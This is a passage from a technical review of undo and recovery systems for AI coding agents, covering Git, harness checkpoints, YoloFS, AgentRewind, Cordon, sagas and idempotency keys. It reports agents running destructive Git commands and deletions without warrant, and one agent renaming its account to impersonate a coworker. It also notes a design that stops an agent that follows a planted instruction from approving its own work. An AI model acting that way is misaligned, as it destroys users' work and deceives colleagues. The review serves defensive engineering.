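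The search finds code that the model produced but doesn't prove the model caused the flaw. The agent may have copied an older function that already lacked the check, or followed a bad line in the project's rules file. The team could compare the model's flaw rate with that of other models that did similar work under the same rules. If 12 of the 285 commits (about 4%) have the flaw and the other models' rate is about the same, replacing the model probably won't help. If their rate is 1%, the model is a more likely cause, though the tasks may have differed too.

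Working out the cause of a change is separate from deciding who must answer for it. Osmani (2026), in *Own the Outer Loop*, argues that an agent can't bear the consequences of a decision, so a person must be able to explain what changed and why it was safe. On this view, labelling code as agent-written adds little, because R. Silva, who merged it, is as answerable for it as if Silva had typed it or copied it from a website. The label could also do harm if people treated it as an excuse.

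In *Someone still has to sign it*, Randall interprets SOC 2 and ISO 27001, two common audit standards, as requiring an accountable approval process but having no rule about who or what wrote the code. The auditor looks for one named person on the change and a different one on the approval. Agents that share a service account fail this test if no person is accountable for their changes.

The argument for labels is that they help a team investigate flawed changes and learn from them. Knowing that Silva approved a flawed commit doesn't help the team find the other 299, because other people may have approved most of them. Labels also let a team focus careful review on the kinds of change that an agent gets wrong. Even Randall, who puts approval ahead of authorship, recommends comparing how often pull requests from agents and from people cause faults in production, which requires labels. He warns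 that such faults are rare and hard to trace to one change, so a team may wait a long time for a clear result.

Both positions can be right because they concern different questions. But the rule that the person who merges is answerable has its own gap when no person reviews the change, as with about a third of pull requests at the company that He and colleagues studied. When routine dependency updates merge automatically, someone has decided once, in a configuration file, to allow such changes if they pass the tests. Randall treats that decision as the accountable act. If a team extends automatic merging to agents' work, its records should link each merged change to the rule that allowed it and to the person who approved the rule.

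## Undoing changes to files

Once a team knows which change to undo, it needs an earlier version of the affected files. Git has one for most source code. For everything else, the team depends on copies that the harness or file system made before the agent acted, and tools differ widely in what they copy.

### What Git can restore

Git restores a file by copying a saved version from its history, so it can recover only the content that was saved there before the agent damaged the file.

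| State of the file before the damage | What Git can restore |
|---|---|
| In a commit on a server | The committed version, even if the local repository is gone |
| In a local commit only | The committed version, as long as the `.git` folder is intact |
| Added with `git add` but not committed | Usually the added version, though it can be hard to find |
| Edited since the last commit | Only the last committed version |
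| New and never added, or ignored | Nothing |
| Outside the repository | Nothing |

Ignored files are files that the project's `.gitignore` tells Git to leave out. Zhong and colleagues point out that these are often sensitive or large. If an agent overwrites an ignored `.env` file containing passwords and settings, Git has no earlier version to restore and won't list the file as changed.

Agents also run Git commands that remove uncommitted work. In *Source file deletion*, a thread on Cursor's forum, the company described agents running `git stash -u`, `git checkout` or `git clean -f` without fully understanding the impact. `git stash` stores uncommitted changes inside the repository, and `git stash pop` can restore them, but it cannot restore new files deleted by `git clean -f`, because Git never saved them. In another thread, *Cursor IDE silently runs git stash + git reset HEAD*, a user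 reported losing all uncommitted changes. Cursor blamed a bug and said that `git stash pop` should bring them back.

An agent with write access can delete or alter Git's history, because the `.git` folder is an ordinary folder. A copy on a server survives this if the agent can't force-push to it. Committing and pushing before a session starts is therefore an easy precaution, but it doesn't protect ignored files or anything outside the repository.

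Zhong and colleagues argue that using Git to track every file the agent can reach would take too much computation and storage, because Git has to scan all the folders for changes, hash each changed file and store another copy of it. Git also records files only at each commit, so it misses any file that the agent creates and deletes between commits.

### Undo built into the harness

Many harnesses automatically save snapshots, called checkpoints, during a session. Some copy a file just before their own editing tools change it. Others save the whole working folder in a shadow repository, a second Git repository separate from the project's own.

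*Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (Bui, 2026) describes OpenDev, an open-source agent that uses both an operation log and snapshots. The log tracks file changes so that the harness can roll them back. A log of the harness's own edits misses changes made by shell commands, so OpenDev also saves snapshots in a shadow repository, and the `/undo` command can restore them. The shadow repository skips ignored files, and OpenDev removes snapshots after seven days.

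Claude Code saves a checkpoint before each user prompt. The `/rewind` command lets the user restore the files, the conversation or both. According to Anthropic, Claude Code keeps file snapshots for the 100 most recent checkpoints in a session and by default deletes them about 30 days after the session last saved one. They have several gaps:

- They don't cover changes made by shell commands.
- They usually miss edits by subagents, which are further agents that the main one starts for part of the job.
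- A restore skips symbolic links and hard links (second names for the same file), and leaves those files as they are.
- They normally miss edits from other sessions running at the same time.

The gap for shell commands is the most serious, because an agent can edit files through the shell at any time. Anthropic's *Rewind file changes with checkpointing*, written for developers who build their own agents, says that checkpoints miss changes made with shell commands such as `sed -i`, a common way to replace text in a file. The hard resets and deletion scripts in the public reports also ran through the shell, so `/rewind` would not have reversed them.

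Cursor's checkpoints are also separate from Git. In 2025, Cursor described them as local snapshots that track only the agent's changes, and warned that they were no substitute for version control. According to a forum reply in *Cursor 3*, the current generation still creates a checkpoint for every prompt that leads the agent to change code.

Cursor's description doesn't mention shell commands, but users have reported losses that suggest a gap in its checkpoints. In *Lost dozens of files*, an agent moved an application's code to another folder with a shell command. When the user restored an earlier checkpoint, Cursor deleted the moved files without putting them back. If the report is accurate, the undo did more damage than the command, because it reversed only half of the move. In *Agent wipes files; not recoverable through Agent Checkpoints*, from September 2025, a user could recover a file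 only through Git. *Incomplete rollback to the checkpoint when working with subagents*, from spring 2026, describes the same gap with subagents that Claude Code has. These are individual reports, and Cursor may have fixed the faults since.

Other harnesses save more often or save the whole folder. Docker's *Snapshots* describes a shadow repository that records the working folder between turns. Salesforce says its Agentforce tool creates a checkpoint after each tool use, including shell commands. Tabnine creates one only when the agent calls a file-editing tool.

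| Harness | When it saves | Shell commands | Another limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Before each user prompt | Not covered | Misses most subagent edits |
| Cursor | On each prompt that leads to code changes | Users report losses | No restore for cloud agents |
| Tabnine CLI | When a tool edits a file | Not covered | No checkpoints in YOLO mode |
| Docker Agent | Between turns | Covered in the working folder | One snapshot can combine many commands |
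| Agentforce | After each tool use | Covered | Requires Git |

Cursor's limit on cloud agents is deliberate, according to a reply in *Restore Checkpoint not an option*, because those agents change files on a remote machine. Tabnine's limit is harder to defend, because its harness makes the checkpoint while waiting for approval, so users who turn approvals off can't use checkpoints to undo the agent's edits.

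Shadow repositories can fail too. IBM warns that its Bob harness disables checkpoints when a project contains other Git repositories. Shadow repositories are also stored in ordinary folders, so an agent that can write anywhere on the disk could damage them as well as `.git`.

### A snapshot around each command

A harness can cover shell commands by saving the files before each one and restoring them if something goes wrong. Yan (2025), in *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents*, borrowed this idea from databases, where a group of changes either takes effect completely or not at all. His prototype, published in December 2025, handles a command as follows:

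1. A set of rules classifies the command as safe, unsafe or uncertain.
2. If the command is safe, such as `git status`, the prototype runs it without a snapshot.
3. If the command is unsafe, such as one that formats a disk, the prototype blocks it.
4. If the command is uncertain, such as `pip install`, the prototype copies the project folder and then runs the command.
5. If the command returns an error, the prototype restores the copy and tells the agent.
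6. If the command reports success, the prototype discards the copy.

The last step is the weak point because an exit code of zero, which signals success, means only that the program did what the command told it to do. A Python script that deletes the wrong folder still returns zero, and the prototype then discards the only copy of the deleted files. In the public reports of damage, agents most often chose the wrong action, and a wrong action usually runs without an error.

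The prototype can also undo changes that should be kept. A test program returns an error code when a test fails, even if the program itself has worked correctly and written a useful report. The prototype would then restore the old folder, deleting the report that the agent needs to find the fault. A build that fails on its last file would likewise lose all the files it had already compiled.

Yan tested read-only commands, forbidden commands, commands that failed and valid changes, with 20 attempts each. All 80 attempts had the intended result. None of them covered the main weakness, which is a harmful command that passes the rules and reports success. The tests also used a very small model, with about 26 million parameters, so they provide little evidence of how a capable agent would behave.

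Copying the folder also took time. For a project of about 250 MB, a package installation took 4.69 seconds without the prototype and 6.51 seconds with it. Yan reports an overhead of 14.5%, but these times imply 39%. If a request led to 100 commands that needed a snapshot, the copying would add about three minutes, and longer for a larger project. Yan suggests that a file system with built-in snapshots could be faster.

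Later systems no longer use the exit code to decide whether to keep a command's changes. Caper, described earlier, has a model examine the command's effects before keeping them. YoloFS, the experimental file system from Zhong and colleagues, keeps the old files throughout the session and deletes nothing on the real disk until the user agrees.

### How YoloFS holds changes back

YoloFS sits between the agent's commands and the real disk. Commands run with YoloFS as their entire file system, so it also covers the files outside the project that Git misses. It uses staging, which means that it holds the agent's changes apart from the real files until someone accepts them. Three structures make this work:

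- **The file store** holds the contents of new and changed files.
- **The override tree** is a map in memory. For each changed path, it points to a file in the store, to a real file at another location, or to nothing if the agent has deleted the file.
- **The session journal** is a list of every change to the tree, in order. YoloFS only ever adds to it.

When a command reads a file, YoloFS looks up the path in the override tree and reads from the real disk if it finds no entry. When a command opens a real file for writing, YoloFS copies it into the store and changes the copy. A rename changes only the map, so renaming a 10 GB file copies nothing.

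After each command, YoloFS takes a snapshot by adding a marker to the journal. It then shows the agent which files the command created, changed, deleted or renamed. If a later command writes to a file already in the store, YoloFS writes a new copy and keeps the old one for the snapshot. The override tree records only the current state of the files, so ordinary file access doesn't slow down as snapshots accumulate. OverlayFS, a standard Linux file system that stacks layers of changes, failed at about 50 snapshots in the researchers' tests.

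To return to an earlier snapshot, YoloFS rebuilds the override tree from the journal. It keeps the records of the abandoned work, so the user can still inspect what went wrong, and the agent can go forward again if it finds that going back was a mistake. Some older file systems, such as ZFS, discard everything after the restored snapshot.

At the end of the session, the user reviews the combined changes and can accept them, discard them or leave them staged. The agent can't make this decision. The kernel identifies the agent's processes by their file system, YoloFS, and stops them from accepting changes, answering access requests or altering the rules, so an agent that follows a planted instruction can't approve its own work.

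### One deletion, step by step

For example, in the invented build from the section on audit logs, a clean-up step in `make build` deletes the uncommitted file `data/prices.csv`.

1. The clean-up step asks the kernel to delete the file, and the request goes to YoloFS.
2. YoloFS finds that the rules allow changes in the project folder.
3. It marks the path as absent in the override tree and adds a deletion record to the journal. The record also notes where the contents were. The file on the real disk stays as it was.
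4. Later commands can't see the file, just as if it were gone.
5. When `make build` ends, YoloFS takes a snapshot and tells the agent that the command deleted `data/prices.csv`.
6. If the agent decides that a build shouldn't delete data, it returns to the snapshot from before the command. YoloFS rebuilds the tree without the deletion, and the file reappears.
7. If the agent overlooks the deletion, the user sees it in the final review. YoloFS deletes the real file only if the user accepts the changes.

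This doesn't depend on the exit code. Yan's prototype would have discarded its copy at step 5 because `make build` reported success. But the clean-up step also removed the file from cloud storage, and YoloFS can't restore it there.

### Why secrets need a decision beforehand

YoloFS can undo a deletion because the old contents still exist, but it can't undo a read. Once an agent has opened a private key, the contents may be in the model's prompt, which the harness sends to the provider. A malicious script could also have sent them to a stranger. Restoring the files doesn't make the key secret again, so someone has to replace it. Only blocking the read avoids this.

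YoloFS controls access with rules for paths. A rule can allow all access, allow reading but ask before writing, allow reading only, ask every time, or deny all access. Each rule covers everything under its path unless a more specific rule applies. A user can give the agent access to a folder but deny access to one file inside it.

When a command tries to access a path that needs the user's decision, YoloFS pauses the program and shows the user the path, the operation and the program's name. The user can decide for this access only or add a lasting rule. If the user doesn't answer in time, YoloFS denies the access.

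In Zhong and colleagues' earlier example of a malicious dependency, YoloFS lets the build start, then prompts the user to allow or deny the dependency's script read access to their SSH key. That prompt is much easier to answer than one about a routine build command. If the user denies access, the agent can see that the read was blocked, return to the previous snapshot and try another dependency.

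The protection depends on the rules. By default, YoloFS asks before a command reads the user's home folder, but in the researchers' tests it allowed operations inside the project without asking. Under such a rule, the agent could read a password file in the project folder unless the user had added a stricter rule for that file.

### How well YoloFS worked

The researchers tested YoloFS on 11 tasks in which a routine command had a hidden destructive effect. For example, a formatter also deleted documentation, and a packaging command deleted the source code. The cause was in a single script the agent could have read in three tasks, behind a chain of scripts in five, and inside a compiled program in three. Claude Code, using Claude Sonnet 4.6, ran each task with and without YoloFS.

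Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in 10 of the 11 tasks. In the remaining task, it decompiled the program first and asked the user what to do. With YoloFS, it noticed and undid the damage in 8 tasks, although nobody had told it to look for destructive changes. In one case, it saw that a code checker had deleted two files, judged this unusual and undid the deletion.

In the other three tasks, the agent saw the changes and accepted them. A deployment script had copied the source code elsewhere and deleted the original folder, which the agent took to be normal for a deployment. An installer had replaced the project's settings with production defaults, and a repair tool had reset two settings files. These changes seemed to fit the tasks, so a list of changed files wasn't enough for the agent to recognize the mistakes.

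YoloFS still had the old files in these three cases, and a user could have rejected the changes. The test had no human participants, so it doesn't show whether a user would have done so. The projects contained only 10 to 41 lines of code, so a missing file was easy to see. In a real session, the final review might list thousands of files from a build, and a tired reviewer could accept a bad deletion among them.

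The researchers also ran 112 routine tasks, each a single file operation, such as copying or searching. A program approved every request and chose "don't ask again" where it could.

| Configuration | Tasks completed | Interactions inside the project | Interactions outside the project | Interactions over all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with YoloFS | 99% | 0 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Claude Code | 98% | 0.8 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
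| Codex | 100% | 0 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Copilot | 96% | 0.7 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| Gemini CLI | 75% | 1.3 | 2.3 | 2.2 |

The interaction figures are averages per task, and the last column also includes tasks involving symbolic links. YoloFS more than halved the interruptions for Claude Code, and nearly all of the reduction came from work inside the project. Codex matched it by letting commands write to the project in a sandbox, but it didn't hold those writes for review. The comparison with Claude Code is becoming outdated, since auto mode has now replaced most of the prompts that YoloFS removed.

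YoloFS read and wrote a large staged file at within 2% of the speed of the normal Linux file system. In a test based on real work on the Linux kernel, it matched the normal speed, except that accepting more than 100,000 files at the end took another 3.5 seconds.

The evidence for the agent's ability to correct itself is more limited than the evidence for the file system. It comes from 11 tasks on tiny projects, using a single model. Even if those tasks were typical of real work, eight successes out of 11 give a 95% confidence interval of roughly 43% to 90% for the success rate. YoloFS also runs only on Linux, so many developers couldn't use it on their own computers.

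### Restoring the agent's context with its files

Restoring files can leave the agent relying on edits that no longer exist, because its prompt still contains the abandoned commands and their results. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, August 2026) addresses this with a system that returns the files and the prompt to the same moment.

AgentRewind records every model response and tool result and saves the project folder in a Git repository outside the project. When the agent gets stuck, it can ask for a list of earlier points, choose one and write a note about what it has learned. AgentRewind then restores the files and the prompt from that point and adds the note. It takes the earlier results from its records instead of running the commands again, so it doesn't resend an email or charge a customer twice.

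The researchers tested this on MettleBench, their own set of 82 long engineering tasks. Each task had an ordered list of hidden requirements. When an agent submitted its work, a program reported back the first requirement it had failed. The table shows the share of tasks completed with two OpenAI models.

| After a failed submission | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Continue from the current state | 62.2% | 33.7% |
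| Start again with notes on earlier failures | 78.0% | 43.1% |
| AgentRewind | 87.8% | 51.2% |

One task illustrates the differences. An agent had to repair a software library and catalogue a set of files, six of which were deliberately faulty and had to stay unchanged. It ran the cataloguing tool with the wrong setting, and the tool overwrote all six. An agent that carried on from there could only make new faulty files, which didn't match the originals. An agent that restarted the task recovered the originals but lost its repairs to the library, and it still hadn't finished after 26 restarts. An agent using AgentRewind went back to just before it ran the tool, kept the repairs and completed the task.

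The researchers then removed one part of AgentRewind at a time. With GPT-5.4, success fell to 65.9% when the system restored only the files, and to 43.9% when it restored only the prompt. An agent that never went back succeeded 62.2% of the time, so restoring only the prompt was worse than restoring nothing. An agent whose prompt describes an earlier state of the files will keep making decisions based on that description. Removing the note reduced success to 51.2%, presumably because the agent repeated its mistakes.

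In a separate test, agents started from identical copies of the failed states of 50 runs. Agents with AgentRewind completed 30% of them, while agents that could only continue completed 8%. The advantage was smaller on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark built by other researchers, where agents with AgentRewind completed 83.1% of tasks and those that could only continue completed 78.7%.

All these results depend on a reliable signal of failure, because an agent that detects no failure has no reason to undo its changes. The checking program alerted the agents to failures, whereas many of the losses in the public reports were discovered only by people.

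AgentRewind also doesn't restore the `.git` folder when the project folder is itself a Git repository. After a restore, the working files would be back in their old state, but commits or a hard reset from the abandoned attempt would remain in Git. This matters more in ordinary work than on the benchmark, because most professional projects have this layout, while only two of the 82 tasks did and 76 had no repository at all. AgentRewind doesn't restore password files either.

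Claude Code's `/rewind` is a simpler form of the same idea. The user chooses the point to return to and whether to restore the conversation as well as the files. The results from AgentRewind suggest restoring both in most cases. If the user restores only the conversation, the agent's prompt will describe older versions of the files unless the user explains the difference.

### Separate working copies for parallel agents

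Several agents working in the same folder can overwrite one another's files, and undoing one agent's work may damage another's. A Cursor user reported in October 2025 that undoing one agent's edit to a document also reverted another agent's edit to a different document (*In 2.0 undo checkpoint is not agent-independent*). Cursor treated this as a serious bug in its reply.

When several agents work on one project, the usual solution is to give each its own copy. Git's worktree feature does this by creating several working folders from one repository, each on its own branch. If one agent makes bad changes, the user can delete its folder and branch without affecting the others. But the folders share the same stored history, so an agent that damages the repository's `.git` folder can still harm them all. They may also share a test database or a build cache.

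When agents work on separate copies, their changes still have to be combined later. Suppose two agents start from the same version of `cart.py`. One changes line 10, and the user accepts the change. The other changes line 80, but its copy still has the old line 10. If the harness copies the second agent's whole file into the project, it overwrites the first agent's change.

*Aegis OS* (2026) avoids this by comparing three versions of each file: the one the agent started from, the one now in the project and the one the agent has produced. If the project's version hasn't changed since the agent started, the agent's version can replace it. If both have changed, the system merges the edits where they don't overlap. It can run a check, such as compiling the program, before writing anything to the project. Comparing every file in full took about half a second for a project of 1,000 files, so *Aegis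 OS* uses file details such as size and date to find the ones it needs to compare.

Edits to different lines can still conflict in meaning. If one agent renames a function and another adds a call under the old name, the merge succeeds and the program breaks. Compiling the program would expose this error in many languages, but not the error that results when one agent starts storing prices in cents and the other adds code that expects euros.

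### Reverting a change that later work depends on

A mistake is easiest to undo when no other changes have followed it. Suppose an agent makes ten commits. The third adds a faulty function for rounding prices, and the fifth and eighth use it. The team has four options.

| Method | Commits still in effect | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Return to the second commit | 2 of 10 | The team loses all the later work |
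| Revert only the third | 9 of 10 | Two commits now call a missing function |
| Revert the eighth, fifth and third, in that order | 7 of 10 | Someone has to redo two features |
| Correct the function in a new commit | 10 of 10 | Someone has to understand the fault first |

The command `git revert` creates a new commit that reverses an earlier one. Git reports a conflict if later work has changed the same lines, but it doesn't detect calls elsewhere to a function that the revert removes. The team has to find those calls by compiling the program, running tests and reading the code. Correcting the function is usually best when the fault is small and well understood. If the commit contains a security hole and is already in use, reverting it and the later commits that depend on it may be safer, because the team can do that before it has worked out a proper correction.

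Checkpoints restore changes less selectively than Git. Tabnine can only restore all files at once. *Never lose your way*, about Amazon's coding tool Kiro, warns that a restore returns each file the agent touched to its complete earlier state, which also removes any corrections a developer has since made to other parts of the file.

YoloFS and AgentRewind also return to an earlier point in time. If an agent discovers after its fortieth command that its fifth was wrong, going back abandons the 35 later commands, including the good ones. The abandoned work stays in the records, but the agent has to redo it or copy parts of it forward. This is a strong reason to show an agent the effects of each command immediately, as YoloFS does, because undoing a mistake found one command later discards almost no other work.

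Parallel work makes late reverts even harder. Before *Aegis OS* accepts one agent's work, it merges other agents' accepted changes into that agent's copy. A faulty change can therefore reach every active copy within minutes, and reverting it in the main project leaves it in those copies until they update.

Teams can make changes easier to revert by accepting work in small pieces that each do one thing. A squash merge makes a whole branch easy to revert but leaves no separate commit for each part. If an agent's squashed branch contains a bug fix and an unrelated redesign, a team that wants to remove the redesign has to give up the fix too or separate the two by hand.

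## Recovering from effects outside the file system

Git and file snapshots can restore files that an agent changed, but they can't retract an email or restore a database on another company's servers. To deal with effects like these, a team can restore a saved state, compensate for the damage with another action, or accept a permanent loss. The choice often depends on what the team set up before the agent acted.

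### What recovery requires

Data can be restored only if a copy exists. A compensating action needs no copy but leaves traces. For example, a refund returns a customer's money, but the statement still shows the charge.

| Action | Usual recovery | What makes recovery easier | What makes it harder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database migration (a change to a database's structure) | Run a reverse migration if it added a column; restore a backup if it removed one | The team keeps the old column for a few weeks | Customers have stored new data since |
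| Deployment | Deploy the previous version again | Both versions work with the current database | The new version has already altered data or charged customers |
| Deleted cloud volume | Restore a copy, or accept permanent loss if none exists | The provider delays deletion | The only backups were inside the volume |
| Published package | Withdraw it and publish a corrected version | Nobody has downloaded it yet | Other people's builds have already run it |
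| Sent message | Send a correction | A queue holds outgoing messages for a few minutes | The message contains private data |
| Leaked key | Revoke and replace it | The key has few permissions and expires soon | Someone has used it to copy data |

The same action on the same service can fall into different classes depending on how it is requested. At the time of the PocketOS incident, Railway delayed deletions requested through its website but not those requested through its older API. An action can also fall into two classes at once. Revoking a leaked key prevents its future use, but nothing can restore the privacy of data that a thief has already copied.

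*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes that teams classify actions as compensable, partially compensable or non-compensable when they write their policies. Non-compensable actions would need explicit authorisation. Teams would have to revise the classification whenever a provider changed its deletion rules.

### Holding back outside effects until the task is complete

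*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) applies the all-or-nothing transactions used in databases to an agent's whole task. The Cordon system receives each tool call before it runs. It makes file changes in a separate copy of the project and holds messages, API calls and other outside actions in an outbox until they are released.

Cordon also records which results influenced which later actions. If an agent summarises a log that contains a secret key and then prepares a chat message from the summary, Cordon links the message to the log. It can block the message even if the message doesn't contain the key word for word.

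A transaction T can complete only under this rule:

complete(T) ⇒ valid(T, C_t) ∧ staged(E) ∧ recoverable(W, D)

where C_t = (I_t, A_t, P_t)

The transaction completes only if three conditions hold. It must be valid under the user's current intent (I), the agent's authority (A) and the system's policy (P). Its outside effects (E) must still be waiting. Cordon must be able to undo its local writes (W) and deletions (D). The t is the present moment, so a permission the user withdrew halfway through a task no longer counts.

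Suppose an agent has to add a currency column to a shop's order database and deploy a new version of the shop that uses it. The agent edits the code, writes a migration script and requests two outside actions, the migration and the deployment, both of which Cordon holds.

If the task passes validation, Cordon writes a manifest listing the file changes and outside actions it is about to carry out. It then moves the files into the real project and releases the migration. It releases the deployment once the migration has succeeded.

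In the abort case, the user says before validation that nothing in production may change today. The task no longer matches the user's intent, so Cordon discards the file changes and cancels both outside actions. The database and the live shop remain unchanged.

If the computer crashes after the migration has run but before the deployment starts, the outbox will list the migration as sent and the deployment as waiting after a restart. Cordon doesn't send the migration again unless it has evidence that the first attempt did not complete. The database now has the new column, but the old version of the shop is still running.

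The old version will probably keep working if the new column is optional, so someone can check the database and release the deployment. If the migration had renamed a column instead, the old version would fail immediately, and the team would have to finish the deployment or reverse the migration under pressure. To avoid this, the team can add the new column, deploy the new version, and remove the old column days later in a separate task.

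Holding effects back has a drawback for agents, which choose each step based on the result of the last. An agent can't react to the result of a migration that hasn't run, so it has to either rehearse the migration on a test database or split the job into several transactions.

Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 workflows that combined five kinds of risk with nine kinds of existing defence. An unprotected agent did the harmful action in all 45. Defences modelled on existing products prevented 14 and detected another five too late, while Cordon stopped all 45. They built these workflows around the risks that Cordon looks for, so the result shows that the mechanism works but doesn't show how often it would miss other harm. When a user approved every request, the average task took 31.4 seconds, including the wait for approval, instead of 25.6.

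In 15 rollback trials, Cordon restored the files every time, with a median time of about 4 ms. A Git reset followed by a clean-up succeeded in 12. These trials measured differences in files, so they provide no evidence that Cordon can recover from a half-finished deployment. Cordon's guarantees cover only the actions that pass through it, so they don't apply when a plugin contacts a service directly.

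### Sagas and compensating actions

Some jobs can't wait for a single release at the end. Garcia-Molina and Salem proposed a method for long database jobs in *Sagas* (1987). A saga divides a job into steps that take effect immediately, and each step has a compensating action. If a step fails after the first k steps have succeeded, the system runs their compensating actions in reverse order:

T₁, T₂, …, T_k, C_k, …, C₂, C₁

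For example, suppose an agent creates a server (T₁), creates a database that runs on it (T₂) and tries to point the company's web address at the server (T₃). If T₃ fails, the system deletes the database (C₂) and then the server (C₁). It undoes the steps in reverse order because later steps often depend on earlier ones.

A saga lets the agent see the result of each outside action before it chooses the next, but other people can also see those results and may start to use them. If a colleague stores customer records in the new database before the compensating action C₂ deletes it, those records are lost. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* describes a similar problem between agents, where undoing one agent's work may require coordination with the others.

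### Retrying a request without repeating its effect

When a request times out, the sender can't tell whether the service never received it, is still working on it, or finished but its reply was lost. Sending it again may create a second server or charge a customer twice. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) cites a test from *UndoBench* (2026), a benchmark of recovery from such faults, in which simply retrying after a lost reply duplicated the effect in 53% of trials.

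An idempotency key prevents a repeated request from taking effect twice. The sender attaches a unique key to the request, and the service stores the key with the result. If a second request arrives with the same key, the service returns the stored result without acting again. The payment company Stripe also rejects a repeated key if the details of the request have changed, according to *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (2026).

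Conventional programs can easily resend an identical request, but a language model rewrites the request each time and may change or omit the key. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* introduces Limbo, a benchmark that tests agents with delayed and repeated requests. *RetryBench* (2026) reports that none of 432 repeated requests in Limbo caused a duplicate when they reused the original key. The duplicates came from requests with missing or changed keys. The harness should therefore create the key, save it before sending the request and attach it to every retry.

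Published summaries of Limbo give different duplicate rates. Wang and colleagues quote 56% to 74% for leading models when a write is still in progress or arrives twice. *RetryBench* cites 65% for GPT-5.6 Sol but 25% for GPT-6 Astra when a write completes late. Both sets of rates are high enough to justify using keys. According to Wang and colleagues, giving every write a key reduced the overall rate from 28% to 4%.

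If a service doesn't accept idempotency keys, an agent can't always avoid duplicating a request, however well it reasons. It may look for the server it asked for, find nothing and create another, just before the delayed first request completes. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* argues that in such cases the agent can at best stop and report that the outcome is uncertain.

Preventing duplicates also doesn't establish whether the original action happened, so a person or program has to check with the service. *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (2026) tested each design 100 times with lost or delayed responses. The full design never repeated an effect, while three simpler designs each repeated one in 66 tests. In their other 34 tests, the service rejected the second request because a precondition no longer held, as when a request changes a price only if it is still $10. A variant of the full design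 that skipped the check after a crash still prevented duplicates but couldn't resolve uncertain outcomes.

Restoring an agent to an earlier point can also make it repeat actions. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, explains that a restored agent writes slightly different requests, which outside services treat as new. The agent may then repeat a payment or reuse a permission that it had already used up. The remedy is to record irreversible effects and check that record after a restore. Wang and colleagues describe a prototype, ACRFence, that does this. Only 27 of the 435 works in the survey offered any rollback mechanism.

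### What other recovery systems restore

Three other designs from 2026 deal with different parts of the problem. The table includes Cordon for comparison.

| System | What it restores | What it assumes about outside services | Main experimental result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cordon | Local files; it cancels outside actions that are still waiting | Every outside action passes through Cordon | Stopped 45 of 45 harmful workflows |
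| Planarian | Local files, running processes and database rows | A compensating action exists, and nobody else affects the same data | Added 1% to 3% to task time |
| ACID-Agent, from *Agentic Transaction* | The agent's workspace and memory | Services allow compensation where a restore is impossible | 10.6% improvement over existing agents |
| POLAR | Nothing; it blocks actions that seem hard to reverse | A handwritten list of reverse actions is correct | Higher task scores in 8 of 18 comparisons |

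Planarian is the only one of the three whose experiments restored data on a remote service. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Planarian*, run the agent's commands in a sandbox and send its requests to outside services through a proxy. For a database request, the proxy does three things in a single database transaction:

1. It saves the rows that the request will change or delete.
2. It runs the agent's request.
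3. It records which rows the request affected, including any new ones.

Planarian reverses the database changes, newest first, and restores the sandbox. It refuses any request that it can't compensate for. The prototype supports only SQL databases. The mechanism in the paper restores rows, so reversing a migration would require further rules.

The assumption that nobody else affects the data is a serious limit. Suppose an agent changes a price from $10 to $12, and a colleague then corrects it to $11. If Planarian then restores the saved row, the price returns to $10 and the correction is lost. Planarian therefore suits a test database or a private copy much better than a live database with many users.

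In 50 database tasks, saving a restore point after every request and later rolling back added 3% to the total time. These tests replayed recorded tool calls, so they measured the time recovery adds but not whether an agent would notice its mistake. In a separate test, agents that could return to an earlier state scored 15 times as high in the game Mario and 1.4 times as high in two other games. Failure is easier to notice in a game than in a database with subtly wrong prices.

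*Agentic Transaction* (Sun, Wang and Li, 2026) focuses on stopping bad intermediate results from spreading. Its data-analysis agent works in cycles of exploration, execution and validation. If a cycle fails validation, the system discards the cycle's file changes and keeps the failed attempt out of the agent's memory.

One validation test compares the model's confidence in its code with and without the evidence it gathered. If the evidence makes little difference, the code may be based on a guess, and the agent tries again. For outside effects, the paper calls for idempotency keys and automatic compensation in reusable tools, but presents much of this as a vision for future systems. The 10.6% improvement comes from preliminary benchmark experiments and doesn't show that the system can reverse outside effects.

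Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, try to identify irreversible actions before they run. A person lists the reverse action for each tool, and POLAR gives each reverse step a score from 0 to 1. An exact reversal keeps its full score, which reflects the person's confidence in the entry. For a compensating action with some loss, the score is:

confidence × (1 − loss)

An action with a confidence of 0.95 and a loss of 0.1 scores 0.855, which passes POLAR's threshold of 0.8. With the same confidence and a loss of 0.2, it scores 0.76, and POLAR blocks it. A sequence gets the score of its lowest-scoring step, so one irreversible step reduces the sequence's score to zero.

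POLAR was tested on airline, retail and telecom customer service, with six models in each. In retail, it often blocked returns and exchanges, which customers may legitimately have wanted. Its reversibility score doesn't measure whether the user wanted an action. In an airline test, the full version improved the average task score by 0.080. A version with no usable reverse actions, which therefore refused almost every change, improved it by 0.087. As Kang and colleagues acknowledge, this gives no evidence that POLAR's scoring works better than refusing changes.

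### Why restoring the agent is often not enough

The November 2026 study by Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems, mostly on question-answering tasks. Restoring the agent's own state to just before the first error would have been enough in 35 of them. In another 56, the error was in the plan, the task description or the rule for stopping, so a restored agent would have repeated it.

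In 68 runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the final failure, but the agents acted on it in only seven. They tried to recover in 34 runs, usually by retrying or changing the plan, but never fully removed the error. A recovery system that waits for the agent to request a rollback would therefore have done nothing in many of these runs.

A language model labelled the runs, and the study reports no agreement rate with human reviewers, so the exact counts are uncertain. More importantly, none of the 95 runs changed a third-party system, so the study can't be used to estimate how often compensation would succeed, and its 35 restorable runs don't provide a rate for agents that deploy software.

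Wang and colleagues describe an agent that needed information from a coworker named Alex Turner. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else and waited 81 turns for a reply. Restoring the agent's memory would have let it try again, but the account would have kept the wrong name. They also compared recovery systems, including Cordon and Planarian, and found that all of them still depend on the outside service once an effect has left the system.

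### When compensation is missing, wrong or too late

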